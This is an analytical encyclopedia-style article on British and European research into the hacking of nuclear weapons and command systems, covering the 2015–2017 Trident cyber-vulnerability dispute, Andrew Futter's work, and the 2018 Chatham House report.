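# British and European Research on Hacking Nuclear Weapons Systems

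## Nuclear command systems and the dispute over Trident, 2013 to 2017

Researchers who study the hacking of nuclear weapons systems examine whether an intruder could interfere with the weapons, or with the networks that warn of an attack and carry the order to fire, and what governments should do about it. The subject drew public attention in Britain in the mid-2010s, during a political dispute over replacing the submarines that carry the country's Trident missiles. Researchers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe later asked whether states should agree not to interfere with one another's nuclear systems.

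Much of the work comes from Andrew Futter, who teaches international politics at the University of Leicester, and from four think tanks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) studies defence and security. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) works for disarmament and arms control, mainly by getting opposing sides to talk to each other. Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, covers foreign policy as a whole. The European Leadership Network (ELN) draws on former ministers and officials from across Europe.

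### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links used to warn of attack, reach a decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a warhead deters nobody unless something connects it to the leaders who make the threat.

A nuclear command system follows a fixed sequence. Satellites and radars detect what may be a missile launch. Crews at a warning centre then assess the signal, which could also be a test, a satellite launch or a computer fault. American practice requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree, a rule called dual phenomenology. If the warning stands, the political leader hears the options and decides. A command centre sends the decision as a coded message, and the crew of a submarine, silo or bomber checks that the message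 is genuine before launching.

In the American case, all this can happen very fast. Jason Fritz's *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control* (2009), a paper for an international commission on disarmament, quotes the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, who said that the warning crew has three minutes to judge whether the signals are real and that the briefing on how the president might retaliate takes thirty seconds. The hurry comes from launch on warning, a posture that allows a country to fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Missiles in silos may be destroyed if they are not launched in time, but there is much less need to rush a launch from a submarine that the enemy cannot find.

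Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. *Hacking UK Trident* (Abaimov and Ingram, 2017) describes four Vanguard-class boats based near Glasgow, at least one of them always on patrol, each taking eight missiles and forty warheads to sea. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch. The order goes to an operations room at Northwood, outside London, and then by radio to the submarine, where two officers authenticate each stage with codes from two safes. The submarine transmits only in an extreme emergency, because doing so could give away its position. If the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the government (one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting), the commander follows the instructions in a handwritten letter from the prime minister, kept in another safe.

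### Always and never

Any nuclear command system has to assure leaders that the weapons will always work when ordered (positive control) and that nobody will ever use them without an order (negative control). The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma in 1992, and *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter 2016), a paper for RUSI, starts from it.

Measures that prevent unauthorized or mistaken launches tend to make a legitimate order harder to carry out, and measures that ensure a launch tend to weaken those protections. A code lock on a warhead protects against thieves and mutineers, but a crew that never receives the code cannot retaliate. According to Fritz, Britain did without such locks so that a submarine could fire even after an attack had destroyed the chain of command. This means relying more heavily on the crew's discipline. Extra checks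 on an order guard against forgery, but each can fail when the order is real. Launch on warning keeps silo missiles usable but leaves little time to discover that the warning was false.

Sometimes both kinds of control are in doubt at once. In 2010 fifty Minuteman missiles in Wyoming disappeared from their crews' monitors for nearly an hour, as Blair recounts in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a New York Times article reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat. The crews could not have launched the missiles on a president's order or seen whether someone else was trying to launch them. A badly installed circuit card had caused the failure, but President Obama ordered investigators to keep looking. Officials told Blair that the investigators found internet connections at the silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance for days or weeks.

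An intruder can work against either demand, so Futter distinguishes between disabling attacks, meant to stop weapons or command systems from working as expected, and enabling attacks, meant to cause a launch or explosion.

The standard protection is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from the internet and other outside networks. An air gap blocks attacks over those networks, but malware can still enter through the software, parts and updates that people must bring in for every computer. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into an air-gapped plant with the help of contractors who did not know they were carrying it.

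### An American report and a British warning

The British dispute drew on an American document, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), from the Defense Science Board, which gives the US secretary of defense independent advice. The board's task force of 24 members spent 18 months on the study and sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the bottom two exploit known weaknesses, while those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in systems that are otherwise well protected. The task force placed only a few states in the top two tiers, including the United States, China and Russia. It thought it was impossible to defend with confidence against attackers at that level.

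The Defense Science Board wrote that the Pentagon regularly evaluated the nuclear deterrent for reliability and readiness, but that nobody had assessed most of the systems "end-to-end" against a top-tier cyberattack. This finding was narrower than later retellings suggest. The task force did not conclude that the weapons would fail, and it expected American deterrence to remain viable for the foreseeable future, because the few states capable of such an attack had a great deal to lose and the United States could probably identify the attacker.

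In November 2015, Des Browne, the Labour defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, cited the American study in an interview with the Guardian, as Tech Monitor reported. He called on the government to assure parliament that it had assessed the whole British deterrent in the same end-to-end way. Without that, Browne told the BBC, there was "no guarantee that we will have a reliable deterrent". The BBC's headline, *Trident 'could be rendered obsolete by hackers'*, was stronger than his statement. The story spread partly because the government had just raised its estimate for the new submarines from £25 billion to £31 billion, with £10 billion more in reserve, and the Scottish National Party had called a Commons debate against renewal.

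Browne's argument puts the burden of proof on ministers. It depends on their being unable to show that they had looked properly, whether or not anyone had hacked Trident. Britain relies on American industry for the missile, its software and its fire-control systems, so it was reasonable for a British politician to worry about a gap in American testing.

Malcolm Rifkind, a Conservative former defence secretary, told the BBC that deterrence has never needed a 100% guarantee that the weapons would work, only an enemy unwilling to risk that they might. This is a good reply to vague doubts about reliability. It is weaker against the case BASIC raised in its briefing for MPs, *A Primer on Trident's Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2016), which asked what remains of deterrence if an adversary has some confidence that it can prevent a launch. A state that had planted the sabotage would know more than the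 British did, but it would still be risking its cities on code that it had probably never tested inside a working submarine.

The Ministry of Defence responded briefly in its press blog, *Defence in the Media* (2015), declining to discuss security arrangements but saying that "we can and do safeguard it from any cyber threat". The claim to protect against "any" threat was bold given the American task force's view of top-tier attackers. A few months later the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, gave a reason for this confidence, saying that submarines on deployment "operate in isolation" and that it was hard to think of a system less susceptible to cyberattack. Datoo (2017), a BASIC researcher, quotes and criticises his remarks.

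### Futter's answer

The ELN published the first substantial reply in February 2016. Browne and Rifkind, who were on opposite sides of the argument, both sat on its advisory board. In *Is Trident safe from cyber attack?*, Futter (2016) begins by observing that Trident runs on numerous computers and "endless lines of code", and that one must therefore assume it is vulnerable in some way.

Futter accepted that a submerged submarine is hard to reach. It does receive radio transmissions, including weather data for targeting and short messages from families, and an attacker could in theory interfere with those. But in the passages that The Herald printed, Futter focused mostly on the time before a patrol. Sabotage of the boat or its weapons would "almost certainly" involve malware introduced during construction, or in port during maintenance and software updates. Espionage is also a risk, since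 a rival that learned a submarine's patrol area or design would not need to sabotage it. With a new class of submarine about to enter production, Futter thought the supply chain deserved particular attention.

Futter concluded that nobody could ever call the deterrent entirely safe from cyberattack, but that this was not in itself a reason to scrap it. He wrote that testing, good security practice and professional crews should contain the worst cases.

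### The claim about submarine radio

Futter wrote in the brief that there was evidence of past attempts by hackers to compromise the extremely low frequency radio that carried launch messages to American submarines, and that one must assume the same of Northwood. This sentence attracted more attention than the rest of the brief, and The Herald put it near the top of its story. The claim is doubtful, but if true it would be the most serious fact in the debate.

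The wording closely follows the summary of Fritz's 2009 paper, which Futter lists in the RUSI paper among the few earlier studies of the subject. In that summary, Fritz mentions evidence of "multiple attempts" by hackers, but the body of the paper contains no account of any. Fritz refers there instead to a Pentagon review that found a potential "electronic back door" into the Navy's system for broadcasting launch orders. The reference comes in a discussion of very low frequency radio, which is a different band. Fritz's sources for the passage are a 2003 article by Blair and a 2004 newspaper report.

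That report, The Christian Science Monitor's *Old weapons, new terror worries*, attributes the discovery to a classified Pentagon commission on nuclear fail-safe procedures, before which Blair had testified in about 1992. The report, too, describes a deficiency that hackers might have used. Blair's later account in Asharq Al-Awsat, based on interviews with military officials, instead dates the discovery to the mid-1990s and places the weakness at a naval transmitter in Maine. In that account, the breach "could have allowed" outsiders to take control of the transmitter. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order without confirmation from a second source.

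The claim of an attempted attack traces back to a weakness. The public evidence for that weakness comes largely from one well-connected expert, the date is uncertain, and the original review is still secret. The weakness is quite believable, especially because the Navy reportedly redesigned its procedures. The claims of attempted attacks are unsupported, and extending them to Northwood is a guess.

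### BASIC's answer

In July 2016 the Commons voted by a large majority to build the replacement submarines, the Dreadnought class. Eleven months later BASIC published its fuller study, by Stanislav Abaimov, a doctoral researcher in cyber security in Rome, and Paul Ingram, BASIC's director. They examined the engineering in more detail than Futter had.

Abaimov and Ingram concede to the ministry that the submarine's networks are physically isolated, which severely limits live access from outside. They also concede that terrorists and criminals could not carry out the attacks they have in mind, so the threat comes from other states. But they calculate that a British submarine, once in service, spends only 30 to 45% of its time at sea. For much of the remaining time, people who repair it, refit it and update its software can reach it. Malware planted then would need no further contact from its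 makers, because they could set it in advance to act on an event such as an order to launch.

The argument depends mostly on this last step, because an air gap stops an attacker who must send instructions to the target but does little against code that already contains them. This also explains why the two sides were arguing about different claims. Fallon's statement concerned submarines "while deployed", and BASIC agreed with it to that extent. BASIC called it "patently false" to infer from this that Trident was safe from hacking, and it has the better case on that point.

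Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. They cite laboratory experiments in which researchers used sound, heat or radio signals to communicate with isolated computers. Most of these experiments were about getting data out of a machine that an attacker had already infected, so they are poor evidence that anyone could infect a submarine's fire-control computer in the first place. For physical security ashore, they rely on the testimony of one junior sailor, William McNeilly, who went public in 2015 and alleged that crew often boarded without a bag search.

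Publicity for the study also drew a less well-supported link between Trident and WannaCry, the ransomware that had just struck British hospitals. *BASIC consideration of Trident subs' vulnerability to cyber-attacks*, from the defence industry trade body ADS, suggested that Trident might be vulnerable because the submarines and the hospitals both used Windows XP. The shared operating system was a concern, but WannaCry spread across networks, and Fritz had already judged it unlikely, though far from certain, that the Windows software on British submarines played a direct part in the launch signal.

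*Hacking UK Trident* called for cyber protection at every stage of the Dreadnought class's construction and across its whole supply chain. According to ADS, the paper estimated that improving Trident's cyber security would cost several billion pounds over 15 years. It also called for planners to consider the cyber threat when choosing weapons, and warned that even heavy spending might not work.

### What outsiders could not check

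Abaimov and Ingram worked only from public sources and said that their conclusions could not be final. The public case that Trident is vulnerable rests on how such systems are built and maintained, and on precedents from elsewhere. Outsiders cannot establish how the navy checks updates before loading them, how separate the systems needed for launch are from the rest of the submarine, or whether testing would reveal a hidden fault. No intrusion into Trident is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that it is secure, because a competent intruder would try to leave no trace and the ministry would have good reason to keep a discovery secret.

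The ministry's position shifted slightly in March 2016, when a spokesperson said that it continually assessed the security of "the whole deterrent programme", including against cyber threats. This was broader than a claim about submarines at sea and closer to what Browne had asked for. The spokesperson did not say who carried out the assessments, what kind of attacker they assumed, or what they had found.

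## Andrew Futter's "Hacking the Bomb" and the case against attacking nuclear systems

Futter's brief on Trident was a small part of a larger project on what hacking might mean for nuclear forces everywhere, which he carried out between 2013 and 2016 with a grant from a British research council. RUSI published his main paper, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, in July 2016, the month of the Commons vote on the new submarines. It deals mostly with how to manage nuclear weapons in an age of hacking. That summer he also set out the case against hacking such weapons in a magazine article that opposed American plans to disable enemy missiles before launch. His book, *Hacking the Bomb*, followed in 2018 with a foreword by Des Browne. According to Taheran (2018), in *December 2018 Books of Note*, its two main points are that governments need to rethink how they manage nuclear weapons in an age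 of hacking, and that it would be dangerous to let the hacking of these weapons become normal.

### What counts as "cyber"

Some writers use "cyber" only for attacks through computer networks. Others include information warfare in general, and a few mean almost anything to do with living in a computerised society. Futter chose the widest meaning. He counts any measure that attacks, disrupts or exploits computers, software, hardware or networks, or the people who use them. This covers a jammed radar, a false entry in a database and a contractor who plugs in an infected drive. He also includes unintended faults, such as badly written code, and the mere suspicion of an intrusion.

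Futter needed a definition this broad because he thinks hacking aggravates the old problems of nuclear control more than it creates new ones. Command systems malfunctioned long before anyone tried to hack them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that very complex systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. Longer and more complicated programs contain more mistakes, which lead to more accidents and give hackers more ways in. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's observation that an event that can happen accidentally "often could be caused intentionally".

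The drawback is that almost any computer fault becomes evidence for the thesis. An accident shows that a system can fail in a certain way, but not that an outsider could reach the system or make it fail at a chosen time. Futter was otherwise careful not to exaggerate. He called talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" probably over-hyped, and noted that nobody had yet died as a direct result of a cyberattack.

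### Who would attack, and why

In Futter's scheme, disabling attacks include sabotaging a missile, blocking the communications that carry launch orders, and stealing information about how a weapon works in order to defeat it. An enabling attack could involve breaking into the launch controls, forging an order, or spoofing, which means feeding a system false information that appears to come from a legitimate source. Spoofing could lead a warning centre to report an attack that is not happening.

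Futter expects states to favour disabling attacks, since a government benefits if its enemy's missiles fail but not if they are launched. He thinks terrorists and other third parties are more likely to want a launch. Sabherwal (2019), reviewing *Hacking the Bomb* for an Indian military journal, reports that the book makes this distinction.

This account of motives makes sense, but the groups with the most reason to cause a launch are also the least able to break into a launch system. BASIC had ruled out terrorists as attackers of Trident for that reason. In slides also titled *Hacking The Bomb*, Futter suggests that such groups would instead interfere with the information that reaches decision-makers, because this is easier and cheaper. The RUSI paper gives an example from July 2014, when hackers took over an Israeli military Twitter account and announced that rockets had hit the nuclear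 site at Dimona.

The always/never dilemma makes it difficult to defend both against attacks that disable nuclear weapons and against attacks that set them off. Futter (2016) argues in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* that the United States and Russia, and to a lesser extent China, have put usability first, and that they worry most about a rival disabling their weapons and so leave more openings for someone trying to set them off.

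### Espionage, sabotage and accidents

Futter considers espionage by far the most common threat. He sees sabotage as rarer but more worrying, and a launch or explosion caused by hackers as the least likely and worst outcome.

Futter dates nuclear espionage by computer from 1986, when Clifford Stoll, an American systems administrator, discovered that a German hacker was searching military and research computers for information on nuclear weapons and missile defence. The hacker was working for the KGB. In 2008 an infected memory stick left in a car park let malware into classified American military networks that an air gap was supposed to protect. In 2011 attackers used Zeus, a program for stealing information, against contractors building Britain's Trident submarines.

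Futter's list of such cases is uneven. It includes China's acquisition of the design of the American W88 warhead, which investigators pursued largely as a case of human spying. Most of the other targets were laboratories, contractors and international inspectors rather than launch systems. The cases matter mainly because the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage. An intruder who maps a network may only want to copy plans, or may be planting code for later use. Futter notes that the operation that produced Stuxnet began by gathering intelligence.

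His best-known examples of failure in a nuclear command system are accidents. In 1979 a technician at NORAD, the North American command that watches for air and missile attack, loaded into a working computer a training tape that simulated a Soviet strike. Missile crews across the United States went on alert. The RUSI paper dates this to October, but the usual date is 9 November. In June 1980 a faulty processor at NORAD twice produced warnings of a massive attack. The loss of contact with fifty Minuteman missiles in 2010 was also an accident. Blair has argued that terrorists might have been able to exploit that failure to cause a launch.

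In 2007 Israeli aircraft with no stealth features flew through Syria's air defences undetected and bombed a suspected nuclear site at al-Kibar. According to press reports, a program called Suter let the Israelis view the Syrian radars' output and take control of them. The hacking is unconfirmed. Futter calls it "alleged" and says it remains unclear whether the code was beamed in from the air or got into the system some other way beforehand. The radars belonged to an ordinary air defence system, so the episode is only an analogy for an attack on nuclear early warning.

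Stuxnet is Futter's strongest example, and the only publicly known cyberattack to have directly damaged a nuclear facility. It interfered with the valves that fed uranium gas into Iran's centrifuges, and later with the devices that set their speed. The malware is well documented, while its attribution to the United States and Israel comes mainly from journalists' sources. One of Stuxnet's architects told the journalist David Sanger that the Iranians were meant to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. But the attack took years of work and detailed knowledge of the plant, and may have delayed Iran only briefly. Its target was also a uranium enrichment plant, which is very different from a weapon on alert.

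Futter also mentions an older claim, made by the former US air force secretary Thomas Reed, that equipment doctored by the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. A KGB veteran has denied it. The public record contains plenty of spying, a few acts of sabotage against nuclear programmes and several frightening accidents, but no confirmed attack on a system that controls nuclear weapons. Futter wrote in 2016 that the direct threat of sabotage was still limited.

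### Five effects on a crisis

Futter thinks the danger is much greater in a crisis. He describes five ways cyberattacks could make a confrontation between nuclear powers harder to control, adapted from a list by the American political scientist Stephen Cimbala.

Hackers could cut or flood communications, so that leaders lose touch with their forces and stop trusting what their screens show. Leaders who see gaps opening in their warning systems may feel they must act before they lose the ability to respond. If they fear that the enemy is about to disable their weapons, they may also stop looking for peaceful alternatives too early. The signals governments use to show how far they are prepared to go may not get through, and a former senior British official told Futter that signalling could be among the biggest difficulties. Attacks also increase the fear of a surprise strike and may give each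 side a false idea of what the other intends, especially if a third party disguises its own attack as the enemy's.

These effects reinforce one another. Suppose a government loses contact with a radar station during a standoff. It cannot tell whether a fault or an attack caused the loss, its opponent's reassurances arrive late or look forged, and it has to wonder whether its missiles will fail next. Futter thinks this could be the start of "mutually unassured destruction", in which states are no longer sure they could retaliate.

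He worries most about the United States' relationships with China and Russia. China is thought to run some of its nuclear and conventional forces through the same command networks, so an American attack on a conventional network could look like an attack on China's deterrent. Russia and the United States keep hundreds of long-range missiles on high alert. Large arsenals might offer some protection, since an attacker would have more weapons to disable. In a later article, Cimbala calls the mix of cyber and nuclear attack more alarming because both countries have cut their forces since the Cold War. Futter expects the fear of hacking to make the two countries less willing to cut further.

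The evidence for the five effects is thin. Futter cites a 2013 Israeli war game in which a regional conflict involving cyberattacks took the United States and Russia to the brink of war, but a game's result depends heavily on the scenario its designers write. Uncertainty could also make leaders more careful, because a government that doubts its own weapons has good reason to avoid a fight. Still, the reasoning is plausible, and a single government reacting badly would be enough to escalate a real crisis.

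### Left of launch

"Left of launch" refers to attempts, including cyber operations, to stop an adversary's missiles before they are fired. These attempts appear to the left of the launch on a timeline of a missile attack, whereas interceptors are used after it.

American officials argued for this approach mainly because they expected never to have enough interceptors, or enough money to buy them, to stop all the missiles that adversaries could build. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2016 that tools for use before launch would give leaders more options and reduce the burden on interceptors. Admiral Archer Macy, who had directed the military's joint missile defence organisation, said, "We cannot simply play catch." The plans named no country, and Futter accepted that they were almost certainly aimed at limited threats from smaller adversaries.

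His main objection is that such an attack has to begin long before any missile is ready to fly, because the malware usually has to be inside the enemy's network by then. An interceptor is fired only after a launch. Futter argues that acting so much earlier turns missile defence into pre-emption.

Russia and China also cannot measure American cyber capabilities or prove that these are meant only for someone else. With missile defense, they can see roughly how many interceptors the United States has and build enough missiles to overwhelm them. Futter thought it highly unlikely that the United States could or would hack Russian or Chinese forces as a prelude to a first strike, but he expected both governments to plan for the possibility. Russia would then have another reason to keep its missiles on high alert, and China would have reasons to enlarge its arsenal and reconsider its promise never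 to use nuclear weapons first.

Futter also worried that if the United States treated hacking missile systems as acceptable, others would do the same, and it might not keep its lead. American nuclear forces depend on more and more software, so the country could lose more than it gains.

These objections are strongest for Russia and China, and weaker for a small hostile state that is fuelling a nuclear missile. The main alternative in that case is to bomb the launch site, which is plainly an act of war, while a missile that fails because of malware may look like bad luck. But a president can have this option in an emergency only if somebody has already broken into the network in peacetime.

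*Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (Futter, 2021), a later primer for European officials, adds two ways in which that could go wrong. The target country might find the malware, and the discovery could set off the crisis the malware was meant to help with. The intruders might also affect a system they had not meant to touch, which would be especially dangerous with weapons on high alert.

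Nobody outside government knows whether the United States has done this to North Korea. The RUSI paper mentions reports that an American attempt to sabotage the North Korean nuclear programme with something like Stuxnet had failed. In March 2017 the New York Times reported a secret American cyber campaign against the country's missiles, and suspicion grew that hacking explained a series of failed tests. In his slides, Futter called it "very likely" that such operations had taken place against North Korea, but treated their link to the failed tests only as a suspicion. By 2021 he was more guarded, writing that the United States "might" have tried and that details were scarce.

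The failures do not show whether the missiles were sabotaged, because new missiles often fail in testing anyway and good sabotage would be designed to look like poor engineering. North Korea successfully tested missiles of intercontinental range later in 2017, so if there was a sabotage campaign, it did not stop the programme. Futter's argument about precedent does not depend on whether there was one, because governments that believe the United States is hacking missiles have a reason to try it themselves.

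### Simple, separate and secure

Futter advises keeping nuclear systems simple, separate and secure. Simple systems are less likely to contain hidden faults. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2013 that the age of the American command system helped to protect it, because parts of it were hard-wired from point to point. A former official told Futter much the same about the British firing chain. The Pentagon was planning to move towards networks more like the internet, which Futter thought would make the systems faster and more capable but also give attackers new ways in.

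Futter uses "separate" to mean that nuclear forces should not share command systems with conventional ones. An attack on a conventional network would then be less likely to look like an attack on the deterrent. According to Sabherwal, the book extends this separation to sensors and planning. "Secure" covers better network defences and physical security, more careful screening and training of staff, and regular tests by outside teams.

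This is sensible advice, but its parts can conflict. Futter also recommends highly redundant communications, and every backup link adds complexity. Separate networks cost more than shared ones. Old equipment wears out, and Futter warns against letting it erode, so a government eventually has to replace it with something that contains more software.

### Objections and later work

Secrecy is the book's most serious problem. In *Book Review of "Hacking the Bomb"*, Bandyopadhyay (2021) notes that Futter often could not verify his arguments because so much of the subject is classified. Sabherwal, a general who headed the Indian army's signals corps, regrets the lack of primary data on attacks against nuclear systems but finds it understandable. He suggests using case studies or war games to test Futter's assumptions about how states would respond.

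Futter interviewed officials for the project in confidence. Several experts told him that some nuclear-armed states rely on foreign hardware and software for their weapons and command systems. A former senior official said that Western attempts to undermine Soviet strategic systems through computers were widespread as early as the 1980s. Both claims would be important if true, but readers cannot check them.

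The secrecy also makes it easy to overstate the findings. The University of Leicester's *Securing nuclear weapons systems against cyber threats*, a summary written for a national research assessment, credits the book and the RUSI paper with showing that some key nuclear systems are connected to unsecured networks. But the RUSI paper itself describes command systems as "almost certainly air-gapped". In his slides, Futter says he understands that Trident submarines are occasionally connected to networks at their base while in port, which is useful but still informed hearsay. The Leicester summary also records that he briefed the Cabinet Office twice in 2018, and US Strategic Command once, so officials with access to the secret evidence at least thought he was worth hearing.

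Bandyopadhyay also complains that the book calls for international norms without offering a blueprint for them, and Sabherwal found no concrete advice for nuclear policy-makers. Futter had already suggested a moratorium on states' cyberattacks against one another's weapons and command systems in his 2016 article. He conceded that verification, attribution and trust would all be difficult, but thought it worth trying because even talks might reduce worst-case thinking. Futter (2019) took the arms-control proposals further in *Managing the Cyber Nuclear Nexus*. The 2021 primer suggests that European states promote a moratorium, but does not explain how anyone would check compliance. This would be harder than counting missiles in silos, because no government will let inspectors search its intelligence agencies for malware.

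The primer clarifies the definition. Futter replaces "cyber" with "computer network operations" and describes the threat as interference by malicious actors, which excludes innocent programming errors. He also adds a third aim for attackers, worsening a crisis in some other way, which fits the Dimona hoax better than disabling or enabling does. His tone is also calmer, and he considers many of the dangers from new technology more manageable than people suggest, although he still calls left of launch "perhaps the most acute concern" in this area.

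More recent American work supports parts of Futter's advice and complicates others. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, agrees that complex networks shared between nuclear and conventional forces make accidental or inadvertent nuclear use more likely. She considers attacks that exploit trust in data the most dangerous, which suggests that spoofing deserves more attention than break-ins at the launch controls. But she finds that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate escalation. Running everything through a single hub is one way to keep a system simple, but it gives an attacker an obvious target.

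## The Chatham House report of 2018 and its evidence

Chatham House published *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) in the same year as Futter's much longer book. Beyza Unal had worked on strategic analysis at NATO, and Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist, had directed UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research. Futter mainly asked how hacking would change relations between nuclear powers, while Unal and Lewis examined the whole weapons enterprise, from chip suppliers to launch orders, for places where an intruder could interfere.

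The 24-page report reviews published sources and draws on a meeting of nuclear, cyber and AI specialists at Chatham House in July 2017. Unal and Lewis tested no systems and left interviews with officials to future researchers. Their account of command systems is mostly about the United States, because the other nuclear-armed states publish so little. They extrapolate much of their general conclusions about nuclear weapons from the American case.

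### Thirteen areas

Unal and Lewis name 13 areas that an attacker might target. They first drew up the list for a chapter in *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (Borrie, Caughley and Wan, 2017), a UNIDIR book. Four areas concern communications: links between command centres, links between allies' command centres, links from command posts to missiles and their launch platforms, and the data that missiles send back in flight. Five concern intelligence and targeting, including weather readings, satellite data and the target information that crews load before a launch. The other four are the position of the launch platform, laboratories and assembly plants, transport, and autonomous robots.

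The platform's position is on the list because a missile fired from a submarine needs its starting position, and many missile systems rely partly on navigation satellites for this. The 2017 chapter describes an accident, involving no weapons, that shows how far a small satellite fault can spread. In 2016 a software error made 15 GPS satellites broadcast signals that were wrong by 13 millionths of a second, and telecommunications systems suffered thousands of errors over 12 hours.

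The list shows where nuclear forces depend on digital data, and an area could be included without anyone having found a flaw there. In 2017 Unal and Lewis called the technologies "cyber vulnerable". In 2018 they wrote that the areas "could be potentially vulnerable", which is closer to what they had shown. They also declined to rank the types of attack, arguing that any of them could compromise an entire system. This is hard to believe, because a stolen list of laboratory staff is much less dangerous than a forged launch order, and they had accepted in their earlier chapter that data theft need not lead to danger.

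### False data and the two-sensor rule

Unal and Lewis describe three ways to attack the information that reaches decision-makers. Data manipulation alters genuine information. Cyber jamming blocks a system or channel so that information does not get through. Spoofing, which Futter also described, supplies invented information. Operators usually know something is wrong when they are jammed, but they may act with confidence on altered or invented data. Spoofing is older than digital networks. In the early 1960s the United States fed false images to Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to test the equipment and its operators.

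The main safeguard against a false warning is dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars detect the missile in flight, so a fault that causes a false warning in one is unlikely to affect the other at the same time. But this works only if the two are independent. A single intrusion where their data are combined could make both appear to report the same attack.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose that each of two independent sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a given period. The chance that both give one is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder has compromised a component they share, such as the computer that processes both signals, and makes both show an attack. False agreement becomes about 100 times more likely, and nearly all the risk comes from the shared component.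 Making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce the chance of two coincidental false alarms to 1 in 100 million, but the total risk would still be about 1 in 10,000.

The real figures are secret, if anyone has calculated them. The NORAD training tape of 1979 shows that the mechanism is possible. It put false data into the warning computers without touching a sensor, although the staff found the mistake in time. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that attacks on sensors would now achieve little, because the United States has so many different kinds that an attacker would need a separate way into each. She is more worried about the hubs that process their data. Unal and Lewis discuss tampering with radars, satellites and warning centres, but by Schneider's argument the centres deserve most of the attention.

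### Compromise before delivery

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker alters a component or program before the victim installs it. Unal and Lewis describe chips that appear to work normally while leaking data, and others that corrupt data or stop working. Most countries buy chips on the world market, and few can check every chip.

Unal and Lewis's main example is North Korea's Unha-3, a three-stage rocket. Most of the components recovered from the debris of a 2012 launch were not under UN sanctions and came from Britain, the United States and South Korea. A UN panel later identified more foreign parts, including pressure transmitters and an interference filter for a camera, in that rocket and in one tested in February 2016. Unal and Lewis conclude that the North Korean missile programme is clearly vulnerable to cyber infiltration, at least through its suppliers.

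The debris shows that there was an opportunity for sabotage, but not that anyone took it. An intelligence agency would have to know which ordinary commercial parts were bound for a North Korean rocket, and those parts would have to be worth altering. A camera filter normally contains no software, so a saboteur could make it fail but could hardly plant malware in it.

The example is more useful as a warning to richer countries, which also depend on parts and software they did not make. Private companies do much of the nuclear weapons work in Britain and the United States. Hackers breached General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010 and attacked Lockheed Martin, which makes the Trident missile, in 2011. Unal and Lewis add that companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their share price and avoid lawsuits, so a government may not learn that a supplier has been attacked.

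### Doubt and overconfidence

Like Abaimov and Ingram, Unal and Lewis describe malware that lies inactive until a launch order arrives. They think this leaves every nuclear-armed state with a dilemma, because it cannot know whether somebody has already infiltrated its systems. They expect this doubt to weaken both deterrence and the confidence of allies who rely on another country's weapons for protection.

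Unal and Lewis also mention that too little doubt can be dangerous, since a secret attack on a nuclear system could leave both sides overconfident and more willing to take risks. They give this point one sentence and cite no source, but *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016), which the Journal of Cybersecurity published in 2017, makes the argument in full.

The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay begin with the openness of nuclear deterrence. A country can parade its missiles through the capital because an enemy that knows about them still cannot stop them all. Each side can therefore see roughly how much damage a war would do, and two governments that agree on this have good reason to settle their quarrel. Cyber weapons, by contrast, depend on secrecy, because a government that describes one well enough to be believed also tells the victim what to repair. The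 victims of Stuxnet, for example, could patch their systems within weeks of its discovery.

Suppose one country has secretly disabled another's nuclear command system before a confrontation begins. The attacker sees no need to back down, but cannot explain why without losing its advantage. The victim believes its missiles still work, so it also sees no need to back down and takes risks it would avoid if it knew the truth. Both may keep escalating, each expecting the other to back down.

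If the victim discovers the intrusion but cannot repair the damage in time, it may make concessions or fire whatever it thinks it can still launch. If it repairs the damage, the old balance returns, but the victim now knows that its opponent was preparing to disarm it. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected compromise the most dangerous case. They think it is most likely when a country with strong hackers faces a weak nuclear power, as when the United States faces North Korea. The temptation to hack is also greatest there, because disabling a very small arsenal might save cities.

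The Chatham House report offers some evidence that states want to be able to hack nuclear weapons systems. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a NATO source, about a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. Its reported aims included using computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet submarines. The details are sketchy, and the documents do not show that the scheme would have worked.

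The argument also requires the attacker to be confident that its sabotage will work, although, as with Trident, it would probably never have tested the code on the real system. Gartzke and Lindsay think that hacking slightly increases a risk of nuclear war that was already tiny.

A large wargame supports the argument's claim about the attacker. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players in 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a country in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear rival. Some teams had a way into the rival's command system, some had a weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither. Having a way into the rival's system made teams overconfident and encouraged aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces, but fear of their own weakness did not push teams to fire first.

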